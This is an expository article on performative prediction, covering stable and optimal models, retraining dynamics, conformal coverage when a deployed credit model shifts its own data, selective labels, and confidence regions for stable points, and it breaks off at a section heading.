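# Performative Prediction and Coverage Guarantees for Policies That Change Their Own Outcomes

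## Models that change the data they are judged on

Performative prediction is a branch of machine learning and statistics that studies models whose use changes the outcomes they predict. The usual example is a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it predicts a high risk of default, and the higher payments then make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) begin with this example in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that gave the field its framework. The bank's lending rule also determines who gets a loan. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) note in *When Predictions Shape Reality* that later records may contain only the loans that earlier predictions led the bank to approve. When the bank refits its model, it therefore uses data on borrowers whom its own rule selected and whose chances of repayment were changed by that rule.

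A useful prediction can also make itself false. A hospital that expects a patient to return within weeks may arrange follow-up care that prevents the return. *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) traces concern about such effects to Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 thesis on economic forecasting and to Herbert Simon, who asked in 1954 whether anyone could publish an election forecast that would still be right after voters had read it. This is possible in principle if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, because some forecast then equals the outcome it brings about. The stable point, the central idea of performative prediction, extends this reasoning to fitted models.

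A bank can cope with changing data by refitting its model often, but it is harder to determine how confident the bank should be in the model's predictions. The usual error margins assume that future cases will resemble the ones used to calculate the margins, and here the bank's own decisions make future cases different.

### Stable and optimal models

Ordinary supervised learning assumes a fixed probability distribution Q over cases Z = (X, Y), where X stands for the features (income, payment history) and Y for the outcome (default or repayment). A model has parameters θ, which may be thousands of weights or a single cutoff, and a loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how badly it does on one case. Its risk is the average loss, Risk(θ, Q) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)] for Z ∼ Q. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a *distribution map*: D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises once model θ is in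 use. The *performative risk* of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

Here θ appears twice, once as the model under judgement and once as the cause of the data, and this leaves two senses in which a model can be best. A *performatively optimal point* is a model with the lowest performative risk, when every candidate faces the data that it would itself cause:

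θ_PO = arg min over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ)),

where "arg min" means the value of θ that makes the expression smallest. A *performatively stable point* is a model that is the best one for the data it causes:

θ_PS = arg min over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)).

In this formula the distribution stays put while θ varies. Deploy θ_PS, collect the resulting data, fit the best model to them, and the answer is θ_PS again. The procedure that looks for such a point is what many organisations already do under the name of retraining. Perdomo and colleagues call it *repeated risk minimization*:

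θₜ₊₁ = arg min over θ of Risk(θ, D(θₜ)).

The formula describes a loop in which we deploy a model, observe the data it induces, fit the best model to those data, deploy that model, and repeat. It assumes unlimited data in every round. With a finite sample, each refit gives only an estimate, and *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this estimate, including its errors, determines the distribution from which the next sample is drawn.

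The framework assumes that the map does not change, so deploying the same model at two different times must induce the same distribution. A lender whose customers still carry debts from last year's interest rates does not quite meet this assumption. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, place cases with memory under a separate, "stateful" version of the theory. The deployer usually does not know the map and sees only samples from D(θ) for the models it has deployed.

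Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that stable and optimal models differ. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the outcome Y equals 1 with probability ½ + μX + εθX. The model predicts ½ + θX, with squared error as the loss. Here μ is how strongly Y depends on X without the prediction's influence, and ε is how self-fulfilling the prediction is. The best fit on data from D(θ) is μ + εθ, so a stable model satisfies θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε). Minimizing the performative risk directly gives θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε).

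With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, a model fitted to data that no prediction has influenced has θ = 0.2. Deploying and repeatedly refitting it moves θ through 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496 towards the stable point at 0.25. The optimal point, at 0.333, has a performative risk of about 0.183, against 0.1875 at the stable point. Its risk is lower because a larger θ pushes the coin further from even odds, which makes it easier to predict. Refitting does not capture this gain because each refit treats the current data as fixed. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic write performative risk as the amount by which a model falls short of the best model on the data it induces, plus the risk of that best model. At a stable point the shortfall is zero, but the best model's risk need not be small. In their version of the coin, with μ = 0 and ε between ½ and 1, retraining still settles at θ = 0, which has the highest performative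 risk.

Much of the theory focuses on stable points, partly because retraining leads to them under conditions on the loss and the map, and partly because a deployer can recognise them. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that a deployer can check stability using data from one deployed model, by refitting and seeing whether the model changes. To certify an optimal point, the deployer would have to know how every other model would perform on the data it would cause.

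Those conditions on the map limit its *sensitivity*, the distance by which the distribution can move per unit change in the model. Two measures of distance are common. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance over which one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other, and a map is ε-sensitive if this distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

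TV(P, Q) = sup over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The letter L denotes sensitivity on this scale. A change can be small in Wasserstein distance but large in total variation distance. If every borrower's income is a round number of thousands and each rises by one dollar, the Wasserstein distance is one dollar, but the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because the event "income is a round thousand" has gone from certain to impossible.

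Total variation suits questions about coverage because it limits how much the probability of any event can change, including the event that the prediction set contains the outcome. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) bounds it for a bank that lends to everyone with a score of at least θ. Receiving a loan changes an applicant's probability of default by λ but does not change their score. Moving the cutoff then affects only applicants whose scores lie between the old and new cutoffs, so the total variation distance is at most λ times their share of the population. Suppose that λ = 0.1 and that moving the cutoff from 0.60 to 0.62 changes the decision for 5% of applicants. Then no event's probability can change by more than 0.005. If the density of scores is at most B everywhere, the map has sensitivity L = λB. The environment is therefore more sensitive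 where loans have a large effect on repayment or where many applicants have scores near the cutoff.

### Exchangeability and split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a reliable error margin to the output of any model, good or bad. It assumes the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that the joint distribution of the random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ is the same in every order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though they are not independent. A sequence is not exchangeable when position carries information, as when ninety-nine borrowers with an old interest rate are followed by one with a new rate.

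The version in widest use is *split conformal prediction*, which holds back some of the data from fitting. For a chosen error rate α, it has four steps:

1. Fit a model f to one part of the data, and choose a score s(x, y) that is large when the outcome y agrees badly with what the model predicts for x. For a numerical outcome the usual score is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|.
2. Compute the scores S₁, …, Sₘ of m held-out cases, the calibration data.
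3. Sort these scores and let q be the ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case with features x, return the set of all outcomes y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

Suppose a bank predicts its loss in dollars on each loan, holds out 99 past loans and sets α = 0.1. It takes the 90th smallest error. If that error is $1,200, the prediction set for a new loan is the predicted loss plus or minus $1,200. If the only outcomes are "default" and "repaid", the set may contain one or both, and a set with both gives the bank no information. With very few held-out cases, the rank can exceed m. For example, the rank is 9 when m = 8 and α = 0.1. By convention q is then infinite, so the set contains every possible outcome.

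The probability that the set contains the true outcome is its *coverage*. If the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, coverage is at least 1 − α. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) add in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that it is at most 1 − α + 1/(m + 1) if no scores are tied. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the sets are then wide. Coverage is averaged over both the calibration data and new cases, so the bank's sets may contain the true outcome less than 90% of the time for some kinds of borrower and more often for others.

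The proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) has three steps, given here for the split version. Let k be the rank ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉ and Sₘ₊₁ the score of the new case with its true outcome. First, the set contains the true outcome exactly when Sₘ₊₁ ≤ q, which happens exactly when Sₘ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all m + 1 scores. Second, the bank fixed the score function before it saw any of these m + 1 cases, so if the cases are exchangeable, their scores are too, and the new score is equally likely to take each rank from 1 to m + 1. Third, it follows that the probability of a rank of k or lower is at least k/(m + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

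Only the middle step assumes that the calibration and new data come from one source, since the first is a fact about sorted lists and the last is arithmetic. Suppose the 99 calibration loans come from D(θ), but the bank then deploys a new rule θ′ with higher rates, so the next borrower comes from D(θ′). Losses grow, and the model's errors with them, so the new score tends to rank near the top. If one new borrower in five has an error above $1,200, coverage is 80%, and a larger calibration sample from the old rule would not fix this. Each change of rule breaks exchangeability, which the bank can restore by keeping the new rule in place, collecting new cases under it and recalibrating, as long as it does not then use the new prediction sets to change its lending.

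### Policies, episodes and returns

A credit decision takes one step. The standard model for a sequence of decisions is the *Markov decision process*. At each time step, the system is in a state s, the decision-maker takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the system moves to the next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one run under a policy, from a starting state to an end such as arrival or a time limit. Its *return* is the total discounted reward, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the rewards 1, 0 and 2 give a return of 2.62. Two episodes of the same policy usually have different returns because actions and transitions are random.

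Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high expected return, ordinarily assuming that P and r do not depend on the policy. In *performative reinforcement learning*, both depend on the policy in use. For example, pedestrians who have learned that a car always brakes may step out in front of it more readily. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe performative prediction as a Markov decision process in which each action deploys a model, the distribution map serves as the transition function, and the distribution after each deployment does not depend on earlier deployments.

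### Uncertainty about a parameter, an outcome and a return

Three different quantities can be uncertain in these settings, and each needs its own kind of statement.

A *confidence region for the stable parameter* is a region, computed from data, that should contain θ_PS with probability at least 1 − α. θ_PS is a fixed number or vector, and the randomness comes from the sample. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, which predates the paper by Gao and colleagues with the same main title, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) explain that such a region is useful because θ is often itself a policy, such as a tax rate or a credit-score cutoff. A government that sets a tax rate needs to know how firmly the data support it.

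A *prediction set for an outcome* concerns the next case, such as whether this applicant will repay. That outcome is random, and more data do not remove the randomness. Even if the forecaster in the biased coin example knows the stable parameter, 0.25, exactly, the likelier outcome still occurs only 75% of the time. A forecaster who wants 90% coverage must therefore list both outcomes in most cases.

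A *return interval* should contain the return of one future episode of a policy. If past and future episodes are exchangeable, the conformal argument applies, with each episode treated as a single case and its return as the outcome. A confidence interval for the policy's expected return instead estimates an average, and it narrows as episodes accumulate. The operator of a thousand cars may care mostly about that average, while a passenger has more use for the interval that covers a single trip.

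Guarantees for these quantities depend on whether retraining has reached a stable point. There, refitting returns the same model, so the deployer has no reason to change it, and past and future cases both come from D(θ_PS). The conformal argument then applies unchanged. In practice, a deployer with finite data only gets close to a stable point, and the coverage of a prediction set under D(θ_PS) depends on how close.

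Until retraining reaches a stable point, each model is built from data collected under the previous model, and deploying it changes the data again. Calibration scores therefore lag one deployment behind, and the estimation error of one round shifts the data of the next. Reaching a stable point may take many rounds. Gao and colleagues point out that in policy-making each deployment is costly and only a few may be feasible, so a guarantee that holds only after many rounds may arrive too late to help.

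In other cases, no stable point exists. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention a navigation service that predicts the fastest route. Suppose it sends every driver leaving a concert down whichever of two roads it expects to be faster, all of them obey, and either road jams if everyone takes it. The recommended road is then always the slower one, and refitting switches the recommendation back and forth forever. If the service can instead choose a road for each driver at random, some split of the traffic makes the two roads equally fast, but any interval it gives for the journey time must then account for the random choice as well as the traffic.

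## A credit score retrained on the borrowers it creates

The navigation service's recommendations never settle because drivers react too sharply to each one. Credit applicants react too, though usually less abruptly. If a score counts open credit lines against them, some close a few before they apply, and the bank then refits its model on applicants who have already adjusted to the old one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this loop settles under a condition that depends on how much the data shift when the model changes and how steeply the loss rises away from the best model.

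### Why retraining settles

The theorem rests on three assumptions, two about the loss and one about the distribution map:

- The loss is β-smooth. Its gradient with respect to θ, which is the pull that one case exerts on the parameters, changes by at most β per unit change in θ or in the case itself.
- The loss is μ-strongly convex. As a function of θ, it curves upwards at least as much as the parabola (μ/2)‖θ‖². (This μ is unrelated to the μ of the biased coin.)
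- The distribution map is ε-sensitive in Wasserstein distance.

Let G(θ) be the model that the bank gets when it refits on data from D(θ). Then for any two models θ and θ′,

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖, with ρ = εβ/μ.

To see why, imagine two copies of the bank, one deploying θ and the other θ′. The first refits by minimizing its expected loss f on data from D(θ), and gets the model G. The second minimizes its expected loss f′ on data from D(θ′), and gets G′, a distance d from G. The proof compares the slopes of f and f′ at G′, in the direction away from G.

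1. The lowest point of f is G, and f curves upwards at a rate of at least μ. At a distance d from G, its slope is therefore at least μd.
2. The lowest point of f′ is G′ itself, so the slope of f′ there is zero, or negative if G′ lies at the edge of the allowed range.
3. Both slopes are averages of the same function of a single case, taken over two different distributions. By smoothness that function changes by at most β per unit change in the case, and the distributions are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart. The two slopes therefore differ by at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖.

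It follows that μd ≤ εβ‖θ − θ′‖, and dividing by μ gives the bound. When ρ is below 1, refitting brings any two models closer together by at least that factor. A standard result, the Banach fixed-point theorem, then guarantees exactly one stable point. Setting θ′ = θ_PS, whose refit is itself, and applying the bound t times gives

‖θₜ − θ_PS‖ ≤ ρᵗ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖.

The error shrinks by a constant factor ρ each round, which optimization theorists call a linear rate. With ρ = 0.5, the bank needs seven rounds to get 100 times closer to the stable point, and with ρ = 0.9 it needs 44. With finite samples, retraining reaches only a neighbourhood of the stable point.

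### Three paths of a one-number model

The smallest useful example has one parameter. A bank forecasts its average loss on a loan with a single number θ and sets interest rates according to the forecast. The actual loss on a loan is

Y ~ N(a + Lθ, 1),

a normal distribution with variance 1, whose mean is a when the forecast is zero and moves by L for each unit of forecast. Under squared loss the best single forecast is the mean, so retraining replaces θ with a + Lθ. The fixed point solves θ = a + Lθ, which gives θ_PS = a/(1 − L) unless L = 1. Squared loss has β = μ, and the Wasserstein sensitivity of this map is |L|, so ρ = |L|. (L is a slope here. The sensitivity in total variation is smaller, about 0.4|L|.)

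The whole path has a closed form, θₜ = θ_PS + Lᵗ(θ₀ − θ_PS). With a = 0.3 and a first forecast of 0, three values of L give three kinds of behaviour:

| L | Fixed point | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.563 | 0.581 |
| 1.5 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.425 | 2.438 | 3.956 |
| −1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

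A higher forecast raises interest rates, which increases losses. With L = 0.5, each extra unit of forecast adds only half a unit of loss, so the remaining error halves every round.

With L = 1.5, each extra unit of forecast raises the bank's rates enough to add 1.5 units of loss, so retraining increases any distance from the stable point at −0.6. A bank that started exactly there would stay, but one that started at −0.7 would move to −0.75 and then to −0.825. A refit on a finite sample almost never lands exactly on −0.6, so no bank could hold that position by retraining.

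With L = −1, a higher forecast makes the bank so cautious that losses fall by as much as the forecast rose. The forecasts alternate forever between 0 and 0.3 and never reach the stable point at 0.15. In every round the forecast misses the mean of the data it causes by 0.3, and any interval built on the previous round's data has the same error.

Suppose that in the case L = 1.5 the bank's software allows only forecasts between −1 and 1. Retraining then moves the forecast from 0 to 0.3, 0.75 and 1, where it stays, because a forecast of 1 causes losses that average 1.8, and 1 is the closest forecast allowed. This forecast meets the definition of a stable point, although it is 0.8 below the average loss. A deployer who sees the forecast stop changing should therefore check whether it has merely hit a limit.

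The bank can stop the alternation at L = −1 by moving the forecast only halfway to the new best fit, which takes it to 0.15 in one round. It can also pool the data from its last two deployments in equal parts. The forecasts then run 0, 0.3, 0.15, 0.075, 0.188, 0.169, with swings that shrink by about 30% per round in the long run. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* develops the second idea into a class of methods, Affine Risk Minimizers, which retrain on data from earlier deployments and reach a stable point for a broader class of problems. Neither method converges at L = 1.5, where the data move in the same direction as the forecast but further. The contraction theorem gives the same result for reactions of equal size whether they reinforce or oppose the forecast, since ρ depends only on the size of the reaction.

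### When an assumption fails

The case L = 1.5 violates ρ < 1 but satisfies every other condition. Perdomo and colleagues use the same model with a = 1 as such a case, and add one counterexample for each assumption about the loss.

Perdomo and colleagues show how retraining can fail without strong convexity. Their loss is βyθ, which is a straight line in θ, with θ between −1 and 1 and the outcome equal to εθ. The point θ = 0 is stable, but retraining from any other point ends up alternating forever between −1 and 1, for every positive ε. Starting at 0.01, for example, the outcome is slightly positive, so the line slopes slightly upwards and the best fit is −1. The next outcome is then negative, and the best fit jumps to 1. Because the loss has no curvature, a small change in the data can cause a large change in the fit. A bank can add curvature by penalizing large weights, and the paper shows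 that a suitable quadratic penalty makes retraining converge for any smooth convex loss if ε is below 1 and the parameter range is bounded. The resulting model is nearly optimal when ε is small.

Performative Prediction removes smoothness by using a loss with a kink, C·max(−1, yθ) + (μ/2)(θ − 1)², where the outcome y is again ε times the deployed θ. If C is large, the best fit is the point nearest 1 at which the first term reaches its floor. Starting at θ = 2 with ε = 0.1, that point is −5. Refitting on the data from −5 gives 2 again.

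Both examples have stable points, but retraining fails to reach them. A stable point exists under weaker conditions than retraining needs to converge. It is enough for the loss to be convex and continuous in the data and the parameters, for the map to be ε-sensitive, and for the parameters to lie in a closed, bounded range. If the map jumps, there may be no stable point, as with the navigation service.

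### The credit simulation

Perdomo and colleagues also ran the loop on a simulated bank, starting from real records. They took 18,357 borrowers from a dataset on Kaggle, a data-science competition site, and balanced the sample so that about 45% had defaulted. Each record has ten features, which they scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Applicants could alter three of them: the share of their credit lines in use, the number of open lines and the number of real estate loans. The bank fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability of default, and added a quadratic penalty on the weights to make the loss strongly convex.

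In the simulation, each applicant wants a low predicted risk but incurs a penalty for changing features, equal to the squared size of the change divided by 2ε. The best response is to move the three features from x to x − εθ, where θ holds their weights in the model. If the weight on open credit lines is 0.2 and ε = 1, every applicant lowers that feature by 0.2 standard deviations. These changes lower applicants' predicted risk but don't affect whether they default. The code in WhyNot, the simulation package that contains this credit model, resets applicants to their original records at the start of each round, so the data depend only on the current model.

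The researchers tried ε = 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged when ε was too large. In a smaller version with two features, both open to manipulation, retraining ended close to the performatively optimal point at a low ε and oscillated at a high one. The theorem guarantees convergence only if ρ is below 1. The penalty gives μ = 1,000/18,357, about 0.054, and β is at least 2, so ε must be below about 0.027. Only 0.01 qualifies, and the theorem doesn't determine whether retraining converges at the other three values. Perdomo and colleagues also tested a version of retraining that takes a single gradient step per round. It converged for small values of ε too, but more slowly. Its guarantee requires an ε smaller than any of the four they tried.

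The simulation is a fair test of the dynamics, but its applicants don't behave realistically. At ε = 1,000, a weight of only 0.01 moves every applicant by ten standard deviations, which no real population would do. All applicants also make the same move, so the deployed model ranks them exactly as it would have if nobody had reacted. Real applicants differ in how easily they can close a credit line or pay down a balance, and those differences can change who gets the loan.

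### A stable model can be the worst one

Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance d between any stable point and any optimal point:

d ≤ 2L_z ε/μ,

where L_z is the most that the loss on one case can change per unit change in the case. The proof weighs a cost against a gain. On the data that the stable model causes, switching to the optimal model costs at least (μ/2)d², by strong convexity. The optimal model has to recover that cost through the change it makes to the data, and this change is worth at most L_z εd. Hence (μ/2)d² ≤ L_z εd, which is the bound.

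Retraining ends near the best model when feedback is weak, as the bound suggests, but with stronger feedback it can end at the worst. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which this happens, as it does in one version of the biased coin. The outcome z equals εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (μ/2)θ², which rewards agreement between model and outcome and penalizes large parameters. Refitting on data from θ gives ρθ, where ρ = εβ/μ, so for ρ < 1 repeated retraining shrinks the parameter to the unique stable point at 0. The performative risk is (μ/2 − εβ)θ². When ρ is above ½, the coefficient of θ² is negative, and 0 has the highest risk in the whole range.

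With β = μ = 1, ε = 0.75 and θ between −1 and 1, a deployer who starts at θ = 1 has a risk of −0.25, the lowest possible. Retraining moves θ to 0.75 and then 0.5625, and the risk rises to −0.141 and then −0.079, approaching 0. Each refit lowers the risk on the current data, but deploying the new model changes the data in a way that raises the risk by more than the refit lowered it. Widening the range of θ can make the loss of performance arbitrarily large.

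The distance bound does not contradict this, because it is uninformative here. In the example L_z equals β times the largest allowed |θ|, so the bound is 2ρ times that largest value. Once ρ exceeds ½, the bound is longer than the distance from 0 to the edge of the range. Miller and colleagues conclude that retraining converges below ρ = 1, but that the performative risk is guaranteed to be convex, and so can be minimized by standard methods, only below ρ = ½. The convexity guarantee also requires *mixture dominance*, which means that any fixed model's expected loss on the data produced by deploying a weighted average of two parameters is no higher than the same weighted average of its expected losses on the data each parameter produces separately.

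For some maps, the risk is convex no matter how strong the feedback is. This can happen when the model shifts or stretches the outcomes in proportion to θ, as in the bank's one-number forecast. There the performative risk is 1 + (a − (1 − L)θ)², which is a parabola for every L except 1, with its minimum at the stable point. The stable point is also optimal because the forecast, unlike a prediction for the biased coin, changes the mean of the outcomes but not their spread.

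With L = 1.5, the best forecast is −0.6, and each round of retraining moves further from it. Miller and colleagues propose first learning how the forecast affects average losses, then choosing the best forecast. Suppose a bank has deployed forecasts of 0 and 0.3 and seen average losses of 0.3 and 0.75. If it knows that the relationship is a straight line, these two points give a slope of 1.5 and a best forecast of −0.6, without a third round. But the bank needs evidence beyond these two points that the relationship is a straight line.

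### Neural networks

Neural networks violate the theorem's assumption of strong convexity because their loss is not convex in the weights, and different weights can produce identical predictions. Applicants react to a model's predictions without seeing its weights, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) lets the distribution depend on the prediction function f. It assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the prediction, as squared error is, and that the size of the loss's gradient is at most M. Each retraining then multiplies the distance between prediction functions by at most √(Cε)·M/μ, so the distance shrinks when this factor is below 1. Here C limits how much rarer a deployment can make any type of applicant, and ε now measures sensitivity in a different distance.

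That distance is the χ² divergence, the average squared relative difference between two probability densities. It is far stricter than the Wasserstein distance. If a new model brings in a kind of case that was impossible under the old one, the divergence is infinite, so the earlier example of round incomes that all rise by one dollar fails the requirement. Mofakhami and colleagues justify this strictness with a problem that satisfies Wasserstein sensitivity and their other assumptions, but in which retraining alternates forever between two models, however small ε is.

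The contraction factor also holds only if any weighted average of two allowed prediction functions is allowed, which is generally untrue of neural networks of a fixed size. For these networks, with squared error, the factor doubles and retraining is guaranteed to reach only a neighbourhood of the stable predictions, whose size depends on how well the network can approximate the ideal predictor.

This theory does not fit the applicants in the 2020 simulation, because they shift their features to values that no record had before. Mofakhami and colleagues replace that behavior with a rule called Resample-if-Rejected. The network gives each applicant a risk score f(x) between 0 and 1 − δ, and the bank rejects the applicant with probability f(x) + δ. A rejected applicant draws new values at random from the population for the features that are easy to change. The doubled factor is then 2(1 − δ)/δ,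 which is below 1 when δ exceeds two thirds. On the same Kaggle data, with a hidden layer of six units, the researchers tried δ = 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Retraining converged at 0.7 and 0.9, as the theory predicts, and did so with larger hidden layers too. The theory makes no prediction for 0.1 and 0.4.

The guarantee depends on a highly unrealistic lending policy. At δ = 0.7 the bank rejects even its safest applicant 70% of the time, so most applicants redraw their features whatever the network predicts. The feedback is weak because the model has little influence on who gets rejected.

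### Borrowers the bank never sees

All of these results assume that the bank observes a full sample from D(θ) after each deployment, but a lender sees outcomes only for the loans it has granted. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) adds this restriction to the framework. The bank sees every applicant's features and accepts those whose score reaches a cutoff.

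They show with a small example how badly retraining on accepted applicants can go. Every applicant would repay. Nine in ten have the feature x = −1 and one in ten has x = 1. The bank's score is θx, with θ between 0 and some maximum B, and it accepts scores of at least 0. A logistic regression on all applicants sets θ to 0, and the bank accepts everyone. But if the bank starts with any positive θ, it accepts only people with x = 1 and sees that all of them repay. Retraining then sets θ to B, which predicts repayment for this group most confidently. The bank keeps rejecting nine in ten applicants, all of whom would repay, and nothing in its data could reveal the mistake. The retrained θ is as far from the full-data value as the range allows, even though the population does not react to the model at all.

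Valdrighi and colleagues propose Robust Repeated Risk Minimization, which uses the features of rejected applicants. For each rejected applicant, the bank needs an interval that contains the probability of repayment. The method replaces the unknown loss with a smooth upper bound on the loss at the less favourable end of that interval. For accepted applicants, it uses the actual outcomes. For logistic regression on feature vectors of length at most R, one robust refit differs from a refit with full information by at most R/μ times the average interval width over all applicants, with accepted applicants' widths set to zero. If κ is the largest such difference and ρ < 1, the robust models end up within κ/(1 − ρ) of the true stable point. Valdrighi and colleagues do not prove that the models settle within that distance.

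The result is useful only if the intervals are narrow, since the interval from 0 to 1 is always valid. To narrow them, Valdrighi and colleagues assume that the probability of repayment changes by at most L_x per unit of difference in the features. With L_x = 0.15, an applicant one unit away from a group that repays 60% of the time must have a repayment probability between 0.45 and 0.75. As the bank deploys different models and accepts different people, the comparison group grows, so the intervals can narrow but not widen.

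The test simulated a lender with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Credit scores rose or fell in response to the bank's predictions, and the simulation included a penalty on the difference in average scores between Black and white applicants. The intervals for rejected applicants narrowed to about 0.08 wide, and the method ended closer to the full-information stable point than any competing method that lacked the missing labels. Pooling data from earlier deployments, which helps against oscillation, did almost exactly as badly as using accepted applicants alone, because all those deployments were missing labels for similar applicants.

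The main experiment gave the method the correct L_x. When the researchers set the constant 50% too high, the distance from the stable point rose from 0.212 to 0.282. When they set it 50% too low, the distance fell to 0.159, but the intervals may then exclude the true probability, and the guarantee no longer applies. The bank can compute conformal calibration scores only for accepted applicants. Even under an unchanged rule, the resulting sets therefore have guaranteed coverage only for future accepted applicants, not for the people just below the cutoff, whom the next model may accept. Data on accepted applicants alone also cannot identify L_x, because under a fixed cutoff the bank never sees how people below it repay. In a further experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimate the constant from a small group accepted at random. To do the same, a real bank would have to lend to some people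 whom its own score would turn down.

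## Confidence regions for the stable point

Even a bank that sees every outcome refits on a finite sample, so its model after several rounds is an estimate of the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues bounded the error of this estimate, but their bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/m), where n is the number of cases per round and m is the number of features plus one for the outcome. With the ten features of the credit data, m is 11, and a hundred times more data would cut the bound by only about a third. Li and colleagues showed in 2025 that the error is approximately normal and shrinks like 1/√n, so the same extra data would cut the error to about a tenth. They also showed how to estimate the error's spread, which gives the bank a confidence region. Gao and colleagues extended the method in 2026 and tested it on a simulated lender, a school programme and a language-model router.

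### Fresh error and inherited error

Two sequences of models start from the same θ₀. The ideal one, θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ), is what retraining would produce with unlimited data. In the actual one, the bank fits θ̂ₜ₊₁ to n cases from D(θ̂ₜ), the distribution that its previous estimate caused. The gap between them has two parts:

θ̂ₜ₊₁ − θₜ₊₁ = [θ̂ₜ₊₁ − G(θ̂ₜ)] + [G(θ̂ₜ) − G(θₜ)].

The first bracket is the ordinary sampling error of the current round. The second is the error carried over from earlier rounds. The bank deployed θ̂ₜ instead of θₜ, so borrowers reacted to a slightly wrong model, and refitting on even an unlimited sample of them would give slightly wrong parameters.

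The bank that forecasts its average loss with one number shows how errors from earlier rounds combine with new sampling error. Its refit is G(θ) = a + Lθ, and losses have variance 1. With L = 0.5, a forecast that is 0.02 too high raises the next round's average loss by 0.01, so the next forecast contains that error plus its own sampling error. The new sample is independent of the old error, so the variances add. If Vₜ is n times the variance of the forecast at round t, then Vₜ₊₁ = L²Vₜ + 1. Starting from a fixed first forecast, Vₜ runs 1, 1.25, 1.3125 and approaches 4/3. With L = −1, where the forecasts alternate forever, Vₜ = t, which grows without limit.

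The central limit theorem gives the same recursion for models with many parameters. At each fixed round t, as n grows,

√n(θ̂ₜ − θₜ) → N(0, Vₜ), with V₀ = 0 and Vₜ₊₁ = ∇G(θₜ) Vₜ ∇G(θₜ)ᵀ + Σₜ.

Here ∇G is the Jacobian of the refit, which measures how each refitted parameter responds to each deployed one. Σₜ is the textbook covariance of a fitted model, H⁻¹ Cov(∇ℓ) H⁻¹, where H is the average second derivative of the loss and Cov(∇ℓ) is the covariance of the loss gradient across cases. If nobody reacts to the model, ∇G is zero and only Σₜ remains. Otherwise the inherited term can only add variance, so a bank that applies the textbook formula in each round understates its uncertainty.

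Li and colleagues proved the theorem for a contraction factor ρ below 1. Gao and colleagues drop that condition for any fixed round, so a bank whose forecasts diverge can still get a valid interval for where ideal retraining would have put them at round 5. It can't turn that interval into one for the stable point.

### Estimating the reaction

The bank can estimate Σₜ from the current batch. Estimating ∇G is harder, because it depends on how the whole distribution moves. The refit G(θ) is the point where the average gradient of the loss on D(θ) is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to θ, which appears both in the distribution and in G, gives

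∇G(θ) = −H⁻¹ E[∇ℓ(Z; G(θ)) ∇_θ log p(Z; θ)ᵀ],

where p(z; θ) is the density of D(θ). The last factor measures how much more or less common a case like z becomes as the deployed model changes. Statisticians call it the score, a term that has nothing to do with credit scores. In the one-number bank it is L(y − G(θ)), the gradient of ½(θ − y)² at the refit is G(θ) − y, and H is 1. The formula then returns L, as it should.

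A real bank doesn't know p. Li and colleagues therefore fit a function s(z, θ) to the unknown score by minimizing the average squared difference between them. Expanding the square leaves one awkward term, the average product of s and the true score. For each parameter j, the product rule turns it into something observable:

E[sⱼ · ∂ log p/∂θⱼ] = ∂/∂θⱼ E[sⱼ] − E[∂sⱼ/∂θⱼ].

The first term on the right is the rate at which the average of sⱼ changes as the deployed model changes. To estimate it, the bank raises parameter j by a small amount η in a copy of its model, deploys the copy to a separate group of customers, and compares the two groups' averages. This takes one extra deployment per parameter in every round, which is feasible for a policy with a few parameters but not for a neural network. Li and colleagues suggest charging slightly different prices in different local markets, which works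 if the markets are otherwise alike. The bank has to choose η small enough that curvature in the response doesn't bias the estimate much, but large enough that sampling noise doesn't swamp the difference.

### Widening the region

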